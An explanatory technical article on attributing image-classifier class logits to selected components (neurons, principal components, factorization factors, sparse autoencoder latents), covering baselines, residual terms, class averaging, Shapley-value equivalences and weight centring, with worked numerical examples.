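# Selecting latent components by their contribution to class logits: thresholds, stability and faithfulness

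## What does it mean to explain a class score by selected components?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "fox" or "church". It computes a score for every label and predicts the one with the highest score. In most current classifiers, the last step computes each score as a sum of many terms, one for each quantity that enters that step. A researcher who wants to know why the network labelled a photograph "fox" can keep the large terms of the "fox" score and drop the rest. The quantities behind the kept terms are the explanation. Computing the terms is easy, but it is harder to decide how many to keep and to check that the network depends on them.

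### From an image to a prediction

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. The grid passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, using weights fixed during training. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations, and a unit that produces one of them is a neuron.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that much of the later research uses as its test case. Its last stage of filters produces 2,048 feature maps for each picture. Each map is a 7-by-7 grid whose values give the strength of one learned pattern at 49 places in the picture. The network then averages each map into a single number, reducing the image to a list of 2,048 numbers called the feature vector. *Network In Network*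 (2013) proposed this averaging step, global average pooling, to replace the layers with many weights that used to end such networks. Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to where in the picture a pattern appears.

Transformers, the other large family of image classifiers, compute the feature vector differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds a learned vector, the classification token, in front of the patch vectors, and every layer mixes information among them all. After the last layer, the token's vector represents the whole image. It has 768 numbers in the Base model and 1,280 in the largest.

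The last layer, the linear head, holds one weight per feature and one constant for each class. To compute a class logit, it multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, sums the products and adds the constant. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many of these networks, has 1,000 classes in its usual form, so the head of ResNet-50 holds about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, describe the whole network as a deep feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. This description does not fit every classifier. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during pre-training and replaced it with a single linear layer when they adapted the model to its final task. With the hidden layer, the logit is not a plain weighted sum of the features.

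A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}}$$

Here $F_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes. A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit introduces a factor that cancels. If "fox" leads "dog" by 1, the network gives "fox" about 2.7 times the probability of "dog"; with a lead of 3 the ratio is about 20. Explanations by components usually work on the logit because it is a sum of terms for one class, whereas a probability also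 depends on the logits of all the other classes.

### Four kinds of component

A component is any internal quantity to which a researcher assigns part of a logit. The obvious candidates are neurons. At the linear head, these are the entries of the feature vector, and each already has a weight for every class, so a researcher can use them without further work. However, training does not ensure that a single neuron represents a single thing that people would recognise. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to methods that treat each channel of a layer as a separate concept.

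The alternative is to look for directions in the space of activations, that is, for fixed combinations of neurons that rise and fall together. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common ways of finding such directions solve versions of one problem. Put the activation vectors of many images into a table $A$, one row per image. Then find two further tables such that

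$$A \approx UV^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each direction in one image. The methods differ in their constraints on $U$ and $V$.

Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles to one another and picks those along which the activations vary most. Its advantage over single neurons is that no other set of the same number of directions reproduces the activations with a smaller squared error. However, if every picture in a set shows a dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variation, and Fel and colleagues warn that the method may then miss it. The amount of a direction in an activation can also be negative, so a reconstruction may contain negative activations in a layer that never produces any.

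Non-negative matrix factorization, by contrast, allows no negative numbers in either table. Its factors can add to each other but not cancel, so they tend to correspond to parts of a thing, which people find easier to name than a mixture of positive and negative neurons. The method needs non-negative activations, which many networks produce by replacing negative values with zero (ReLU).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The components it learns are called latents. Its encoder computes how much of each latent is present, and its decoder adds the corresponding directions back together. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers, an SAE may have many more latents than inputs, but only a few can be active at once. The reason, according to *Position*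 (2025), is that a dataset may span many concepts while a single image contains very few. A researcher may therefore hope that one latent matches one concept more closely than one neuron does. Some designs encourage sparsity by penalizing the size of the active latents, while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues keep a fixed number of latents for each vector and set the others to zero.

The formula uses ≈ because all three decompositions leave part of the activations unexplained, and that part can contribute to the logit. The components also depend on which images the dictionary is learned from. The older methods that Fel and colleagues review build a separate dictionary for each class, using only images of that class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train one dictionary for all classes, so a single wheel component can contribute to the score of every vehicle class with wheels.

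### Why anyone drops components

A head that takes in 768 or 2,048 features produces as many terms for every class. Decomposition does not always shorten the list. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, turns 768 activations into 8,192 latents. Even smaller networks have many features. The autoencoder in *SALVE* (2025) starts from the 512 features just before the head of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

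To understand one component, a person has to look at pictures that activate it strongly and work out what they share. At one minute per feature, doing this for ResNet-50 would take 34 hours. Wong and colleagues asked people to guess a model's behaviour from its features, showing them five features at a time.

Many of the terms will be small, but few need be exactly zero. After averaging, a ResNet feature is zero only if its map is zero at all 49 positions. With a sparse autoencoder, most latents are inactive on a single image, so most terms are zero. But different images of a class can activate different latents, which makes the combined list longer.

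Wong and colleagues instead retrained the head to use only some 20 to 30 features per class, which shortens the list by changing the model. Selection shortens only the explanation and leaves the model as it is. The dropped terms are still part of the logit, and many small terms can add up to a large one. Whether the kept components explain enough of the logit therefore depends on the selection rule, which might keep a fixed number of components or stop once the kept ones reproduce the prediction.

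Researchers rank components by their contribution to the class score, which at the linear head is each component's activity times its weight for that class. Activity alone is a poor guide to which components belong on the list. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. A component for grass may be strongly active, and any good description of the activations would include it, but it may contribute little to recognising the dog.

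### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation addresses why the network labelled a particular photograph a fox. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, ranks the features separately for each image, so two pictures of foxes may get quite different lists. What the network generally uses to recognise foxes is a question about the class. We can answer it by inspecting the head's weights for "fox", which do not depend on any image, or by summarising local explanations from many images.

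Fel and colleagues take the latter approach and distinguish two class-level quantities. A component's prevalence is how often it is the most important component in images of the class. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. A component can have either property without the other.

A local explanation and a class summary can select different components. Suppose that one fox photograph in fifty shows snow, and that in those photographs a snow component adds more to the "fox" logit than any other component. The snow component would rank first in the local explanation of each of those photographs but might not appear in the class summary. This difference matters most for errors, because a misclassified picture is often untypical of the class the network assigned to it, so a summary of that class may explain little about the error.

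### The score and the name

A component's contribution is calculated, but its name, such as "fox ears", comes from people who look at the images on which it is active and write down what they see. To check which parts of an image matter, Geng and colleagues blur a region and accept it only if the component's activation falls below a set threshold. A person then compares the accepted regions across many images. For one ResNet-50 feature, these regions included both the ears of foxes and the tops of churches, and Geng and colleagues suggest that their triangular shape may be the reason. Researchers call a component polysemantic when it responds to several things that people would name differently.

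If someone had seen only the fox pictures and called this feature "fox ears", the name would have been too narrow, but the feature's contribution to each logit would have been the same. Nor is a fitting name evidence that a component has a large contribution. A ready-made vocabulary may not have a name for every component. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found components, such as one for ship masts, that were missing from an existing set of human annotations of object parts.

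### Stability and faithfulness

A reader would want a list of selected components to be stable and faithful. *Stability* is how far the selected set stays the same despite changes to the input, the data, the decomposition or the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) gives a similar general definition, which covers changes to the input, the training data or the model's settings. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation matches the changes in the model's output when someone alters the named components. This is a narrower form of the definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), in which a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input.

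Loan refusals, which Shanklin and colleagues take as their case study, show that an explanation can be stable without being faithful. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Suppose a lender's model refuses people almost entirely because of their existing debts, but the lender's notices always give the same two reasons, a low income and a short credit history. The list is perfectly stable, because it is the same for every applicant and would stay the same however the model was retrained. It is also unfaithful, because an applicant who earned more and waited a few years, with the same debts, would get another refusal.

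That notice might well convince the people who receive it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and insist on separating it from faithfulness, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in cases with legal consequences.

Less obviously, explanations can differ between similar applicants and still be correct. Suppose a second lender's model counts debts and late payments almost equally, and its notices have room for one reason. Two applicants whose debts differ by a few dollars could receive different reasons, and each notice would correctly give the larger one. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers often treat different explanations of similar inputs and outputs as a sign of unfaithfulness. That inference would be mistaken here, because the model treats the two applicants almost identically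 and only the order of two nearly equal terms has changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. An auditor could remove the listed reasons from an application and see how much the model's score changes, or remove everything else and see whether the application is still refused. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two kinds of measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

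## How is a class logit split into one number per component?

At the linear head, the split follows from the way the network computes its scores. Let $z_1, \dots, z_d$ be the activations in an image's feature vector, $W_{cj}$ the weight of activation $z_j$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ the constant for that class. The logit is then

$$F_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{cj}\, z_j$$

The contribution of component $j$ to the logit of class $c$ is the product $W_{cj} z_j$, a definition that Geng and colleagues also use. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the logit. Setting $z_j$ to zero would lower the logit by $W_{cj} z_j$ (or raise it, if the contribution is negative), whatever values the other activations have.

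The constant belongs to no component and is the same for every image, so it cannot explain why the network gave a label to one image and not to another. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) set it to zero in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* because it had little or no effect on classification performance. The formula also measures every contribution relative to an activation of zero. The next section compares this baseline with others, such as the dataset average, which give different contributions.

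### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has five components, three classes called A, B and C, and no constants. For one image, the activations are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

| Component | Activation | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
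| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Logit** | | | | | **7.5** | **5.6** | **3.0** |

The network predicts A, and softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of about 86, 13 and 1 percent.

Component 1 makes the largest contribution to A's logit, 4.0 out of 7.5. Component 4's contribution is negative, so the four positive contributions add up to 8.0, which is more than the logit. A percentage is therefore ambiguous unless its denominator is given, since component 1 supplies 53 percent of the logit but 50 percent of the positive contributions. Component 1 also adds more to B than to A, so its large contribution to A does not explain why A scored higher than B.

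### Why the weight or the activation alone misleads

Ranking components by the size of their weights for A would put component 5 (0.6) above component 3 (0.5), although component 3 adds 1.0 to the logit and component 5 adds only 0.6. Ranking by activation would tie components 4 and 5, although one lowers the logit of A and the other raises it. It would also give the same order for every class. Component 2 would rank second for B, although its contribution to B is smaller than those of components 3 and 4.

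More generally, the activation and the weight each depend on an arbitrary scale, so neither is a reliable measure alone. If we multiplied one component's activation by ten and divided its weights by ten, their products and every logit would stay the same, but the component would rise in a ranking by activation and drop in a ranking by weight.

Some researchers measure a feature's importance by its weight alone. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers whose final features are all either 0 or 1, and defined a feature's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight. For Bewick's wren, a North American songbird, nodes 690 and 153 are among the five most important features by this measure, with scores of 0.0922 and 0.0879. Both are 0 in correctly classified pictures of the wren, so they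 add nothing to the wren's logit in those pictures.

The absolute weight still indicates how much the logit would change if the feature turned on. In a wren picture that the network misclassified, nodes 690 and 153 were both 1, while two other important features, normally 1, were 0. If the two nodes have negative weights and the two missing features have positive ones, as seems likely, the four changes together lowered the wren logit by about 0.36. But taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the importance scores don't show which features support the class and which count against it. The problem is limited with binary features, because the weight equals the contribution whenever the feature is 1. Ordinary activations also vary in size, so the weight alone doesn't give their contribution.

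Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested several importance scores on a GoogLeNet network for ImageNet. For each of 100 photographs, they removed ten filters from the network's hidden layers, one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. A filter's activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with that fall. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation, had a correlation of 0.49 when averaged over inputs between a baseline image and the photograph. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92. At a linear head the gradient is the weight, so these three scores correspond to the activation alone, the weight alone and the contribution.

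The correlation of 0.92 somewhat overstates how well gradient times activation performs. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that their test favours it because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. At a linear head, the correlation would be exactly 1. The ten filters were also the top ten by another importance score, so the correlations do not cover the thousands of filters that ranked lower. The activation alone is still a poor measure, because in a network with ReLU it is never negative and so cannot show whether a unit raises or lowers the logit.

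In other architectures the activations at the head can be negative, and a negative activation with a negative weight gives a positive contribution. Geng and colleagues therefore recorded the sign of the activation separately. They compared how often a feature was active in a class with how often it was selected, meaning that it was among the top contributions needed to reproduce the prediction. In a Vision Transformer, one feature was active in 78.1 percent of a class's images and selected in 10.0 percent. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, a negative activation was present in 93.0 percent of the images of another class and selected in 9.3 percent. Part of this gap comes from a lenient definition of "active", which included any activation at least as strong as the weakest one ever selected for that class. Still, describing these classes by their most frequent activations would include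 many features that seldom appear in the explanations.

### Changing the components

The same arithmetic works for principal components, factors and SAE latents. Write the feature vector as $h$ and the weights of class $c$ as a vector $w_c$. A decomposition expresses the feature vector as

$$h = d_0 + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + e$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to component $j$, and $f_j$ is the amount of it in this image. The offset $d_0$ is the same for all images; in principal component analysis it is usually the average feature vector. The residual $e$ is whatever the decomposition fails to reproduce. If we put this expression into the head, we get

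$$F_c = (b_c + w_c \cdot d_0) + \sum_j f_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j) + w_c \cdot e$$

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Component $j$ now contributes $f_j (w_c \cdot d_j)$, which is again an activation times a weight. The new weight is large when the direction raises neurons that have positive weights for the class. If each direction contains a single neuron and there is no offset, the formula reduces to the one for neurons.

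The new weights do not depend on the image, so a researcher needs to compute them only once. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes them for DINOv2, a Vision Transformer that learned from images without labels. The paper's SAE describes 768 activations with 32,000 latents, about eight of which are active for each image patch. Multiplying the dictionary by the weights of a linear classifier gives one number for each pair of latent and class. The same multiplication works for any task with a linear output, and the paper also uses it to estimate depth and divide images into regions.

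In the worked example, suppose a dictionary has two latents and no offset. Latent 1 has direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) and activation 5. Latent 2 has direction (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and activation 2. Together they reproduce (4, 3, 2, 0, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Latent 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
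| **Logit** | **7.5** | **5.6** | **3.0** |

The logits are unchanged, but the explanation is different. Latent 1 merges the first two neurons into one term. The evidence against A, the −0.5 from neuron 4, is no longer visible because it is now part of the residual, where the 0.6 from neuron 5 cancels it.

### What the residual can hide

The residual is zero for every image if the directions form a full basis, with as many independent directions as there are neurons. Principal component analysis provides such a basis if every component is kept. Its directions are at right angles, and each activation is the dot product of the centred feature vector with the direction. But for ResNet-50 this replaces 2,048 neurons with 2,048 components, so most users keep only the first few, which brings the residual back. The same choice arises in class-wise neural PCA, which finds principal components separately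 for each class. Non-negative factorizations with few factors nearly always leave a residual, and so do SAEs, because so few of their latents are active at once.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a small residual term in the logit. In the example, the residual accounts for about 6 percent of the squared length of the feature vector, but its share of the logit is 1 percent for A, 9 percent for B and 17 percent for C. The shares differ because the residual term depends on how the residual lines up with the weights of each class, which the squared length does not measure. The length of the residual gives only an upper limit, since $|w_c \cdot e|$ cannot exceed the length of $w_c$ times the length of $e$. For class A this limit is 2.2, and the actual value is 0.1. A residual of the same length in another direction could have lowered A's logit by more than 1.9, which is A's lead over B.

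The derivation in the DINOv2 analysis replaces the activations with their reconstruction and has no residual term, although the SAE explains only a little over 88 percent of the activations' variance. Under the usual definition of explained variance, the typical length of the residual could be up to about 35 percent of the typical distance of an activation vector from the average. We can't tell from the explained variance how much the residual affects the class logits.

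In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) kept the residual in the formula and measured the effect of removing it. They factorized the last feature maps of ResNet-50 separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using between 5 and 50 components. They then passed the reconstruction through the head and compared the resulting logit with the original. Their relative error is the sum of the absolute differences over a set of images, divided by the sum of the absolute logits. With a linear head, this is the residual's share of the logit, averaged over images.

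Principal component analysis had the smallest error. Non-negative factorization came close, though the gap grew with the number of components. Clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the centre of its group, did worst. More components gave better agreement. When Zhang and colleagues used the reconstructed model as a classifier, with at least 30 components from either of the better methods, its accuracy was 2 to 5 percent lower than the original's. That test may slightly understate the loss, because the classifier chose among only five classes.

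For SAEs, the clearest figures come from language models, which predict the next token from a large vocabulary. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations of Llama-3-8B with their SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and ran the rest of the model unchanged. At layer 30, close to the output, the prediction loss rose from 5.29 to 6.21 bits, and the altered model's top prediction matched the original's only 67 percent of the time. The match rate was 15 percent at layer 12 and below 1 percent at layer 4.

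These numbers do not carry over directly to a linear head. In Llama the error passes through further layers, which can amplify it, whereas at the head it enters the logit once, as $w_c \cdot e$. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also imposed the same sparsity rule on every SAE, including any trained under a different one, which may have made some reconstructions worse. But a residual two layers from the end can change a third of a model's predictions, so it may not be harmless in a classifier either.

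The residual is the logit minus the constant terms and the sum of the contributions, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. It should appear next to the contributions of the selected components for each class discussed. Otherwise a reader might think the listed latents account for the whole logit, when part of it isn't attributed to any latent.

### Splitting a contribution over the image

In networks that end with global average pooling, each contribution divides further. The activation $z_j$ is the average of a feature map over $P$ positions, so if $a_j(p)$ is the value of the map at position $p$, then

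$$W_{cj}\, z_j = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{W_{cj}\, a_j(p)}{P}$$

For ResNet-50, with 2,048 maps of 49 positions each, a class logit becomes a sum of 100,352 terms. We get a component's contribution to the logit by adding up its terms over all positions, and a position's contribution by adding up the terms of all components at that position.

Suppose the maps in the worked example have four positions. If component 1 has the value 4 at all of them, each position supplies 1.0 of its contribution to A. If component 2 has the value 12 at one position and 0 at the others, its entire contribution of 2.4 comes from that one position. A list of contributions would not show that the first reflects something spread over the picture and the second a single detail.

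Zhou and colleagues introduced the sum over components under the name class activation mapping. They wrote the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale. They enlarged the grid of position totals to the size of the image and displayed it as a heatmap. Because the weights differ between classes, the same image has a different map for each class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

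They also used the maps to find objects, by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20 percent of the map's maximum. The network had learned from labels alone. In 37.1 percent of ImageNet test images, none of its five guesses had both the right label and an accurate box, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network that had learned from boxes. This suggests that much of the evidence for a class lies on the object. The split holds by arithmetic, so this result doesn't test it. A map that highlighted the background would be just as correct if the background raised the logit.

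The value at a grid position depends on a region of the image wider than the matching patch, called the unit's receptive field. A highlighted cell therefore shows where the network detected a pattern, but not the pattern's exact outline. A Vision Transformer that classifies from its classification token does not average over positions, so the contributions at its head do not split by position.

Factors and latents can be split over positions if the decomposition comes before the averaging. Zhang and colleagues decomposed the activation vector at each position and then averaged the factor activations, so each factor has its own map, as does the residual. The order matters for an SAE because its encoder is not linear, so the latents it computes from the averaged vector will generally differ from the average of the latents it computes at each position.

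### Averaging over a class

To describe a class instead of a single image, researchers often average each contribution over the images of that class. The weight is the same for every image, so the average contribution is the weight times the average activation, $W_{cj}\,\bar z_j$. The average contributions plus the constant equal the average class logit over those images.

Such averages can pick out informative components. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters by their importance over a class's images, then trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring filters. In four tasks with five labels each, where chance accuracy was 20 percent, 20 filters chosen by activation gave 60 percent accuracy, and 20 chosen by gradient times activation gave 84 percent. Gradient times activation again did better than activation alone, though a filter that helps a new classifier isn't necessarily one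 the original network relies on.

The result depends on which images we average over. The images labelled with a class include some that the network got wrong. Geng and colleagues instead average over the images that the network assigned to the class, which leaves those out but includes images of other classes that the network mistook for this one. Averaging over an entire dataset is riskier. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, a latent that is active only on foxes has an overall average one-thousandth of its average on foxes, so the "fox" explanation may omit it and include components that are weakly active everywhere.

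Even an average over the right images doesn't show how the contribution is distributed among them. If one fox photograph in fifty shows snow, and the snow component adds 5 to the "fox" logit in those photographs and nothing in the others, its class average is 0.1. A component that adds 0.1 in every fox photograph has the same average but never matters much to any prediction, while the snow component may decide the prediction for the whole subgroup with snow.

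Positive and negative contributions can also cancel when averaged. If a component adds 2 to the logit in half the images and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average contribution is zero. When principal component analysis uses only the images of one class and subtracts their average, every component has an average activation of exactly zero on those images. The average logit then comes entirely from the constant terms, and the class averages contain no information about the components.

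A histogram of a component's contributions would reveal the snow component, as would the share of images in which the contribution exceeds a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, that share would be 2 percent of fox photographs for the snow component and zero for the steady component.

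## What changes when contributions are measured from another baseline or against another class?

Multiplying an activation by its weight compares the activation with zero, but the comparison can start from any other value. Choose a baseline activation $r_j$ for each component, compute the logit that the head would give for these baseline activations, and subtract it from the actual logit:

$$F_c(z) - F_c(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{cj}\,(z_j - r_j)$$

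The constant $b_c$ appears in both logits and cancels. Each term on the right is the contribution of component $j$ relative to the baseline. If every $r_j$ is zero, the terms are the products from the previous section.

In the worked example, suppose the five components have average activations of 3.5, 1, 2, 0.5 and 0 over the dataset. (Component 5 is active so rarely that its average rounds to 0.) The head computes a logit of 5.05 for A from these averages, which is also A's average logit over the dataset because the head is linear. The image's logit of 7.5 is 2.45 higher, and the five components contribute 0.5, 1.6, 0, −0.25 and 0.6 to this difference.

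Component 2 now ranks first, and component 1 drops from first to third because it is almost as active in the average image as in this one. Component 3's contribution becomes zero because its activation is exactly average. Setting component 3 to zero would still lower A's logit by 1.0, but setting it to its average would change nothing, so tests that use zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results.

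The baseline also determines whether a component contributes when its pattern is missing. An inactive component contributes nothing with a zero baseline, but $-W_{cj} r_j$ with a mean baseline. Under the mean baseline, component 2 would contribute −0.8 to A in an image where it was inactive. The mean baseline also makes the list of contributions longer. For the DINOv2 autoencoder, a zero baseline gives about eight non-zero terms per image patch, whereas a mean baseline gives a small term to almost every latent that is ever active.

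### Four methods that agree on a linear head

Several attribution methods reduce to $W_{cj}(z_j - r_j)$ at a linear head when they share a baseline. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient, which is $W_{cj}$ here, by the activation's difference from the baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the usual form of this method has an implicit baseline of zero. Integrated gradients instead uses the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual activations. Averaging matters in a non-linear network, but at a linear head the gradient is $W_{cj}$ everywhere on the path. Occlusion replaces one activation with its baseline value and records how far the logit falls, which is $W_{cj}(z_j - r_j)$ because the other terms stay the same.

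To compute Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, we start with every component at its baseline and switch the components to their actual values one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the change in the logit when we switch it, averaged over all possible orders. At a linear head, switching component $j$ adds $W_{cj}(z_j - r_j)$ to the logit regardless of which components were switched before it, so this is also its Shapley value.

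This argument assumes a single baseline vector. In practice, people often compute Shapley values from a set of background images, and the result then depends on how they fill in the components that have not yet switched. Interventional averaging draws those activations from the background images, ignoring the switched components, and gives the formula above with the background average as $r_j$. Conditional averaging draws them only from images that match the switched components' values, and gives the same result if the components are statistically independent.

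Conditional and interventional averaging can give very different results when components are dependent. Suppose a sixth component has zero weight for A and always has the same activation as component 2. Under conditional averaging, whichever of these components switches first also determines the other's activation, so it is assigned the contribution of both. Each ends up with half of component 2's 1.6. The sixth component therefore gets 0.8 even though it has no effect on A's logit, whereas interventional averaging gives it zero.

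Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used the equality to check their code. They trained a linear classifier on 32,768 latents from the language model GPT-2 Small to separate positive from negative film reviews. Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the latents identically. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Because these methods all compute the same number at a linear head, their agreement there does not independently confirm the ranking.

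### Choosing a baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an image of zeros, because the background of those images is zero. For DNA sequences they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, used a white image for photographs. With a reference image, each $r_j$ is the activation that the network computes for that image, which may be nonzero even if every pixel is zero.

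In a network that ends with ReLU and average pooling, an activation of zero means that a filter detected its pattern nowhere in the image, so zero is a reasonable baseline. Zero doesn't have this meaning where activations can be negative. The meaning of zero also depends on the decomposition. Principal component analysis first subtracts the mean activations, so a zero baseline for principal components is a mean baseline for neurons. Comparing the top neurons with the top principal components, both ranked by activation times weight, therefore changes the baseline as well as the components.

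In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured contributions from the average over a class's own training images. They were looking for subgroups within classes, such as the 15 percent of hummingbird pictures that clearly show a bird feeder. Using the class average makes the component for such a subgroup stand out. However, a pattern that is equally active in every hummingbird picture contributes nothing to any of them, even if it separates hummingbirds from all other classes. Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the network's dependence on the feeder by removing that component's contribution wherever it was positive, meaning wherever the component added more than it does in the average hummingbird picture.

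A badly chosen baseline can decide the outcome of an evaluation. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to neutral sentences and tested whether they could use attribution scores to identify the latents whose activations had changed. With the original sentence as the baseline, every unchanged latent would have scored exactly zero, making the test far too easy, so they used an average over training sentences instead. Changed latents ranked above unchanged ones 79 percent of the time when they added a clause, but only 52 percent when they deleted a sentiment word, which is barely above chance. The baseline may be part of the reason. A sparse latent has an average close to zero, so after its word is deleted, $z_j - r_j$ is close to zero too.

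The same difficulty arises with pixels. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) kept only the pixels that an explanation marked as supporting the predicted flower species, then measured that species' share of the combined probability of the top two species. The share rose from 0.715 to 0.778 when they blurred the other pixels but fell to 0.700 when they set them to zero, so the choice of filler decided whether the selected pixels seemed to support the prediction.

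### What softmax cancels

The weights are ambiguous too. Suppose we add a number $v_j$ to the weight of each component $j$, using the same $v_j$ for every class. Every class's logit then changes by the same amount, $\sum_j v_j z_j$, which softmax cancels, but the contribution of component $j$ to each logit changes by $v_j z_j$.

Subtracting 0.7 from all three weights of component 1 in the worked example changes them to 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5. The logits fall to 4.7, 2.8 and 0.2, but the probabilities are still about 86, 13 and 1 percent. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. However, component 1's contribution to A drops from 4.0 to 1.2, below component 2's 2.4.

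Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that, for class activation maps, a shift of this kind can brighten or dim parts of a heatmap, or turn positive regions negative, without changing the probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) calls individual logits "meaningless on their own" because adding the same function of the input to all of them, whatever the function, leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that separate training runs could produce equivalent models with very different logits.

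In practice, ordinary training restricts this freedom. For one training image, gradient descent changes $W_{cj}$ in proportion to $(y_c - p_c)\,z_j$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $y_c$ and $p_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so the changes sum to zero and a component's average weight over all classes does not change. With 1,000 classes, random starting weights nearly cancel, so this average starts close to zero. Weight decay, which is commonly used in training and shrinks all weights, pulls it closer still. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the steps for each weight separately, do not preserve the average exactly. Anyone with access to the head can check the average by computing it from the weights.

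### Centring the weights

One remedy removes the shared part, whatever its size. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, subtract from each weight the average weight of that component over all $n$ classes:

$$\tilde W_{cj} = W_{cj} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{kj}$$

A component with the same weight for every class now contributes nothing. In the worked example, A's contributions become 0.93, 1.0, 0.47, −0.57 and 0.3, so component 2 contributes slightly more than component 1. The contributions add up to 2.13, the amount by which A's logit exceeds the average of the three logits. The original and shifted weights give the same contributions.

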